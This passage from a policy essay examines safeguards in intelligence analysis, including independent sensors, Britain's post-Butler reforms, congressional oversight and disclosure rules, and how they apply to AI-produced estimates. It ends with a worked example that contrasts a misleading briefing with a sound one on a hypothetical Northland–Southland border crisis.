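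In both cases the safeguard prevented a possible catastrophe, because the sensors did not depend on the computer that had failed. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack on the screen is real. Suppose also that the sensors miss 1% of real attacks, and show nothing 99% of the time when there is no attack. If they show nothing, the odds of an attack fall from 1:1 to 1:99, or a probability of 1%. A second screen fed by the same computer would show the same missiles whether or not they existed, so it should not change the officer's estimate.

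This safeguard should work just as well with AI, because it requires only another way of observing the same fact, not an understanding of how the system reached its answer. If a system reports that an army has left its barracks, staff can check the claim against a new satellite photograph, provided they look at the photograph themselves instead of asking the system what it shows. They can't check a claim about a foreign president's intentions this way, because no sensor can observe them.

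The checks also took only minutes because the officers knew whom to call and had practised doing it. An agency that replaced its image analysts with AI might have no one left who could read its photographs.

### Britain after the Butler review

In his 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons, Lord Butler tried to stop ministers from using the Joint Intelligence Committee's authority to support their own case. He recommended that the committee's chair be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and therefore probably in their last job. The government also appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis, and the committee's staff gained more capacity to challenge draft assessments.

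A test came in August 2013, after a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron wanted Parliament to support military action against Syria's government. This time the committee's chairman, Jon Day, set out its judgement in a letter under his own name, which the British government published separately from its legal case. He wrote that the Syrian government was highly likely to be responsible, but that the committee was less confident about why it would launch such an attack at that moment. The Commons voted against action by 285 to 272.

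Readers could distinguish the committee's judgement from the prime minister's argument, so the letter avoided the main fault of Tony Blair's foreword. It is unknown whether the reforms made the judgement more accurate. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, and most later evidence has pointed to the Syrian government, but a committee working under the old rules might have reached the same conclusion.

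This separation would suit AI analysis. A senior official could sign a short statement of the system's conclusions and how far anyone had checked them, and ministers could make their case in a separate document. The separation would not correct errors in the system's analysis, though.

### Legislators and job protection

Legislators who can see the analysis may catch a leader who misrepresents it, but only if they read it. In 2002 members of Congress could consult the full estimate on Iraq before they voted on the war. *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. Bob Graham, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, did read the estimate. Its dissents troubled him and he voted against the war, but most senators voted for it.

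Agencies can also resist oversight. Riehle notes that in the 1990s the CIA refused to give documents to Congress's audit office, arguing that only certain committees could oversee it. A request from a committee with that authority is harder to refuse. Zulauf's report, for example, answered a letter from the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

Congress has more influence when it controls something the president wants. In June 2026 lawmakers let an important surveillance power, Section 702, expire because they did not want Pulte to have it. Curlee and Feinberg say pressure from Congress led Trump to nominate Clayton as the permanent director. This pressure did more to change who ran the agencies than any report had, but letting Section 702 expire also meant losing a source of intelligence.

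A bill now before the Senate would put the analytic standards into law, so that a director could no longer change them alone. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says the bill would also require agencies to tell Congress when they refer a current or former employee for prosecution. Curlee wants to go further by having ombudsmen report directly to Congress and requiring written notice to Congress before anyone removes them. Curlee also wants to require written notice and an independent review when a senior member of the National Intelligence Council is removed.

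Requiring notice may not be enough to protect officials from dismissal. The law required 30 days' notice before a president removed an inspector general, one of the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside departments. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again. CIA officers have even less protection, because their director can dismiss them whenever it seems advisable in the national interest. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that courts can review such decisions only on constitutional grounds.

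Protection from dismissal would still matter for an AI system, even though threats of dismissal don't affect it, because an official who dislikes its answers can switch to another model or change its instructions. The public is much less likely to notice that than the firing of a well-known analyst. The people who keep the logs and run the tests would also need protection, because a leader could still intimidate them.

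### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Meant to prevent | Main test | Result | With AI analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written standards | Careless or slanted analysis | Reviews of finished reports since the 2000s | Reports easier to compare; no proof of better accuracy | Weak unless reviewers score accuracy |
| Recorded dissent | False agreement | Iraq, 2002–03 | Mostly recorded the error; removed some claims from a speech | Useful if dissenters have their own evidence |
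| Competing team | A settled but mistaken view | Team B, 1976 | Added errors | Risky if officials choose the team's assumptions |
| Devil's advocate | Surprise | Israel, October 2023 | Did not prevent it | Weak if objections are automatic |
| Ombudsman | Pressure on analysts | US election analysis, 2020 | Mostly recorded it, after the election | Needs logs and the right to rerun questions |
| Independent sensors | Acting on a computer error | False missile warnings, 1979 and 1980 | Prevented the error | Strong for observable facts, no help with intentions |
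| Separate British assessment | Ministers borrowing analysts' authority | Syria, 2013 | Kept judgement and policy apart | Good against laundering, not against wrong analysis |
| Legislative access | Leaders misrepresenting analysis | Iraq vote, 2002 | Informed the few who read it | Depends on access to the original output |
| Protection from dismissal | Fear of giving bad news | Inspectors general, 2025 | Failed; a court recorded the breach | Must cover the people who test and log the system |

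## What should a briefing on AI analysis say?

Even an agency with good logs and protected staff has to decide how to word its briefings to leaders. The closest research on this comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the Joint Intelligence Committee, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the research to learn how analysts should tell ministers and senior officials about findings that came wholly or partly from AI.

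### What British officials wanted

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and on a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials, all held between June 2023 and January 2024. In the exercise, the senior officials discussed an election security scenario using output from a fictional AI classifier.

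The officials in the exercise examined the AI findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only grounds for a high-stakes decision. All were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and wanted other intelligence to back up the results. Those who understood the technology led the discussion, while one of the others "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

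The exercise is weak evidence because it involved sixteen people discussing one fictional scenario, and they knew researchers were watching. It also measured what made officials comfortable, which may not be what leads to good decisions. If a system is better than the experts, an official who insists on a second source that people can interpret will sometimes reject a correct warning. The officials' distinction between events and causes is sounder, because a photograph can confirm that troops have moved but not why.

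Hughes and colleagues recommend giving technical detail in layers. Anybody should be able to understand the assessment, and readers who want to know how the system performs could ask for a technical annex. Experts would offer a short, optional briefing on the system's limits before a high-stakes meeting that depends on AI findings. A formal programme would accredit AI systems, and each agency would check whether a system suited the particular problem. The expert briefing is a good idea, but the ministers who most need it may be the most likely to skip it. Making it a fixed part of any meeting where an AI estimate could decide the outcome would be safer.

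Another of their suggestions would discard too much information. Analysts would reduce a model's error rates and other measurements to two scores, for accuracy and past consistency, and then combine these into one "statistical confidence" rating that would help determine the wording of the assessment. A leader who heard only "medium" could not tell whether the system had a poor record or had a good record but kept changing its answer.

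It is unclear how much of this Britain has adopted. The study recommended that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who maintains professional standards for British intelligence analysts, write guidance on AI. PHIA (2025) has since published standards requiring assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive and auditable, but the 2024 study had listed all four as existing requirements. No public document seems to show that Britain has set a threshold for disclosing AI use, begun accrediting systems or introduced the expert briefings, though the agencies may have done some of this in secret.

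### When should the leader hear that AI was involved?

Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at the National Intelligence University, wants the fullest disclosure. In 2026 she proposed that analysts separate AI's contribution from their own and describe the prompts they used. She also wants agencies to keep audit logs and review cases where AI led them to a wrong judgement.

Most participants in the British study wanted much less, and thought a finished assessment would usually need to state only that AI had played a part. They thought even that might burden the reader if AI had done something minor, such as helping to corroborate a source. One official worried that describing a tool in detail could lead ministers to give it too much weight.

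In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), written during a fellowship at Harvard, US intelligence analyst McMahon points out that analysts may not know when AI has sorted or retrieved the data they rely on. A promise to disclose every use of AI would therefore be unreliable.

The American rule falls between these positions. ODNI's directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can withhold this notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. That exception makes sense for a report to a foreign ally, but it is hard to see why an agency would need it with its own president. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency has not modified, so it may not require an analyst who takes an idea from an ordinary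 chatbot to say so.

Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 ODNI signed a separate American standard for how analysts should cite AI-generated reporting and AI tools. Pangea Research, which publishes guides to open-source research, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. The citation should give readers enough detail, such as the model version and the prompt, to judge the tool's contribution. But the standard covers public and commercial information, so a system that works only from secret cables would seem to fall outside it.

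At least one agency already labels AI products for senior readers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" on products that no human has worked on. In June 2025 Breaking Defense reported that the label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said the president and military commanders needed to know this so they could ask further questions.

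Analysts can interpret "substantially influenced" in many ways. A more useful test is whether the main judgement would change if the AI's contribution turned out to be wrong. If it would, the leader should hear about the AI at the start. A leader would not need to hear about the machine translation of a routine speech, but should be told if the case for war depended on one intercepted sentence that a machine had translated. The test works less well when AI has chosen 50 cables out of 10,000 for an analyst to read, because nobody knows what was in the others. The agency should at least record that AI made the selection.

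### Whose judgement is it?

McMahon also wanted to amend the American analytic standards to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their "own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning. That was sensible for the models of 2024. With a superhuman system, the requirement would force analysts either to replace the system's estimate with a worse one of their own or to claim they had reached a judgement independently when they had not.

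The 2025 directive is easier to reconcile with superhuman analysis. It holds staff accountable for analysis derived from AI and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace an AI finding when appropriate. A briefer can take responsibility for asking the right question, reporting the answer accurately and describing the system's track record honestly, without claiming to have reached the answer alone.

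McMahon's advice to separate facts from descriptions still applies. He imagines a surveillance team watching a suspected spy who runs red lights, drives the wrong way up a one-way street and then stops. An AI summary that said only that the suspect drove "evasively" would hide an inference. Similarly, a briefer should tell the leader that field hospitals have arrived at a border before adding that this looks like preparation for war.

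### What if the leader doesn't care?

Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told a University of Virginia conference in April 2026 that she doubted many policymakers understood or cared about tradecraft, the methods that analysts use to source, test and express their judgements. She added that leaders frustrated by the secrecy behind intelligence conclusions may turn to their own AI models, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). A related complaint in The Cipher Brief is that the American standards put relevance to decision makers fifth among nine tradecraft rules.

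Congress may soon accept part of this objection. A bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) published in May would put the standards into law and require most assessments to include a section explaining their sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives. It would exempt anything under 300 words and everything written for the President's Daily Brief. Those products would still have to meet the standards, but the president might not see how they do.

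Hersman is probably right that few leaders want a lesson in method. But if secrecy about sources and methods drives leaders to chatbots, telling them less about how analysts reached a judgement could drive more of them there. Leaders also care about method when it affects a decision. Brent Scowcroft asked the president's briefer for evidence, and the officials in the British exercise asked for more assurance about AI than they were used to getting. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, who spoke on the same panel as Hersman, said that Iraq had taught analysts to state their confidence and admit gaps in their intelligence. A president can want to know about those gaps without wanting to hear which analytic rule requires analysts to report them.

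Briefers should tell the leader, in ordinary language, the facts about method that could change the decision, and staff should keep everything else ready for questions. Hughes and colleagues note that Britain's Covid inquiry heard that Boris Johnson struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs, so a briefer should not assume that a leader will understand a calibration chart.

### A poor briefing on a border crisis

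Suppose Northland has massed troops on its border with Southland, and a president has to decide whether to send two battalions to help Southland. Staff ask an AI system for the probability that at least 1,000 Northland soldiers will enter Southland within 30 days and stay for 48 hours or longer. They ask the question 20 times. The median answer is 62%, and the answers range from 48% to 74%. Two other models give 58% and 31%.

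A hurried briefer might tell the president:

> Our analysts assess with high confidence that Northland is likely to invade Southland in the coming weeks. Several advanced AI models support this view because Northland's tanks have reached the border. Sending two battalions now would probably deter an invasion.

This sounds reasonable, and the tanks really are there, but every sentence misleads the president.

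| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Our analysts assess" | The estimate came from an AI system, so this is laundering. |
| "with high confidence … likely" | Nobody rated the confidence as high. The phrase also mixes confidence with probability, and "likely" could mean anything from 55% to 80%. |
| "invade … in the coming weeks" | The staff's question gave a minimum size, a minimum stay and a deadline. |
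| "Several advanced AI models support this view" | One of the three models put the chance at 31%. The sentence also presents the source of the estimate as a second opinion. |
| "which is why" | When staff removed the reports about tanks, the main system's estimate fell only to 60%. When they removed the reports about field hospitals, it fell to 41%. |
| "would probably deter it" | Nobody asked the system about this. An official's preference now looks like a finding. |

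The briefer also left out that the government has no source inside Northland's general staff.

### A sound version

The following page would take between two and three minutes to read aloud.

> **Northland and Southland, 5 May, 6 a.m.**
>
> *Judgement.* An AI system puts the chance that Northland will invade Southland by 4 June at 62% (likely). Our analysts did not produce this figure.
>
> *Question put to the system.* "What is the probability that at least 1,000 Northland soldiers will enter Southland by 4 June and stay for 48 hours or longer?" A short raid would not count.
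>
> *Basis.* The system has forecast 90 similar crises more accurately than our best specialists. In 11 of them it gave a chance between 55% and 70%, and seven of those ended in an invasion. We have moderate confidence in the basis for this estimate, because we have no source inside Northland's general staff.
>
> *Other results.* Staff ran the question 20 times, as planned, and took the middle answer. The answers ranged from 48% to 74%. Two other models gave 58% and 31%. The model that gave 31% put more weight on Northland's claim that this is an exercise.
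>
> *Checks.* Staff confirmed the nine reports that matter most. An image analyst found the field hospitals in a photograph taken yesterday. Without the hospital reports, the estimate falls to 41%. Nobody has been able to check whether Northland's president has decided to attack.
>
> *Your briefer's view.* Your briefer wrote down 45% before seeing the system's answer, because this president backed down in two earlier crises. The system had the records of both, so the briefer has left the system's figure unchanged.
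>
> *What would change the estimate.* In further runs, it rose to about 80% if Northland called up its railway troops, and fell to about 35% if the hospitals left.
>
> *For you to decide.* The decisions left to you are whether to send the two battalions and how much risk to accept. Nobody has tested how well the system predicts Northland's response to the battalions.
>
> *Provenance.* The system used reports received by 9 p.m. yesterday. The annex gives the model version, its instructions and every run. Nobody edited the results.

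If the president has only 20 seconds, the briefer could say, "An AI system that has beaten our best specialists on crises like this estimates a 62% chance of invasion. Another model estimates 31%, and we have no source inside their general staff."

### Why the page uses 62%

Before they saw any results, the staff decided to run the question 20 times and use the middle answer, so nobody could pick 74% or 48% to suit a policy.

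The range from 48% to 74% shows how much the system's answer varies between runs, not how far it could be from the truth. The track record is a better guide to that, but it includes only 11 similar forecasts. Seven of those 11 crises led to invasions. That is 64%, close to what the system predicted, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. Only a longer record would narrow this second range.

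The three models' estimates average 50%, but a simple average gives the main system no extra weight for having the best record on such crises. It also counts the second model's agreement in full, though that agreement adds little if the two tend to make the same mistakes. The third model's disagreement deserves attention. When staff removed Northland's announcement of the exercise, the model's estimate rose from 31% to 54%, so most of the gap came from the weight it gave the announcement. The president can now ask whether Northland has announced exercises before past attacks.

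The briefer's 45% has its own paragraph for a similar reason. Averaging it with the system's estimate would give about 54%, and the president would not know that the two estimates were quite different. If the briefer's view deserved a weight of one tenth, as in the earlier example of the troop estimates, the best combined figure would be about 60%. The president would hardly notice the difference between that and the system's own estimate, but might well want to know that someone who has followed Northland's president for years expects him to back down.

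The briefer would have had a stronger case for changing the estimate if the system had lacked the records of the earlier crises. Staff could then have added the records and rerun the question, and the briefer would have put both results on the page and explained the difference.

### What should the agency keep?

The annex lets the president's staff check the page, and lets the agency find out later what went wrong. It should contain:

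- the exact question, with the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true
- the model version and its standing instructions
- the material that the system could use, and what it could not see
- every run, including those that staff did not use
- the checks, with the errors they found
- the briefer's first estimate and the time it was written
- any human changes to the system's wording or figures.

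After the meeting, staff should add what the briefer told the president and any further questions anyone asked the system. Otherwise, an inquiry could establish that the page showed 62% but not that the briefer had called an invasion "almost certain".

The 2025 directive already requires part of this. Agencies must audit their AI systems, register each model, track its provenance, and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. None of these duties clearly requires an agency to save the runs it decided not to use, which an investigator would need to detect selective reporting.

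According to Pangea Research, the citation standard requires analysts to preserve a fast-changing source for at least a year if it helped shape their conclusions. A year is too short for AI estimates. American agencies withdrew Curveball's reports about four years after he began talking, and in that time a supplier might have retired a faulty model. Agencies should keep the saved answers for at least as long as they keep the assessment, because they may no longer be able to rerun the question.

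### Which parts rest on evidence?

No experiment seems to have tested a page like this on political leaders. Evidence supports some parts fairly well, but others rest mostly on judgement.

| Part of the page | Support |
|---|---|
| A number beside the word "likely" | Good evidence. In several experiments, people understood probabilities better with numbers. |
| Leaving the system's figure unchanged | Fairly good evidence that people often give their own views too much weight, though mostly from tasks unlike political briefing. |
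| A fixed number of runs and a rule for choosing the answer | Arithmetic shows how easily somebody could otherwise pick a convenient run. |
| Telling the leader that AI produced the estimate | An American rule and a judgement about honesty. Experiments suggest that it may reduce trust. |
| Checks, and what nobody could check | Officials in the British exercise wanted this kind of assurance. How much to include is a judgement. |
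| The dissenting model | Evidence that models share errors makes disagreement worth investigating. Showing it to the leader is a judgement. |
| The briefer's separate view | Judgement, with some support from research on independent estimates. |
| What would change the estimate | Judgement. American standards already ask for such indicators where appropriate. |
| Leaving the decision to the president | Judgement. No later event can show how much risk the president should have accepted. |

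The paragraph about other results is the most likely to backfire. A president who doesn't want to send troops may remember only the 31%, just as Barack Obama heard a range of estimates about Osama bin Laden's compound and settled on 50/50. Leaving out the 31% would avoid that, but it would also let the briefer hide any conflicting result. The page therefore gives the 62% first, and the paragraph that gives the 31% also explains why the two models differ. An agency could test this order by showing officials different versions in an exercise and asking them an hour later how likely they thought an invasion was.
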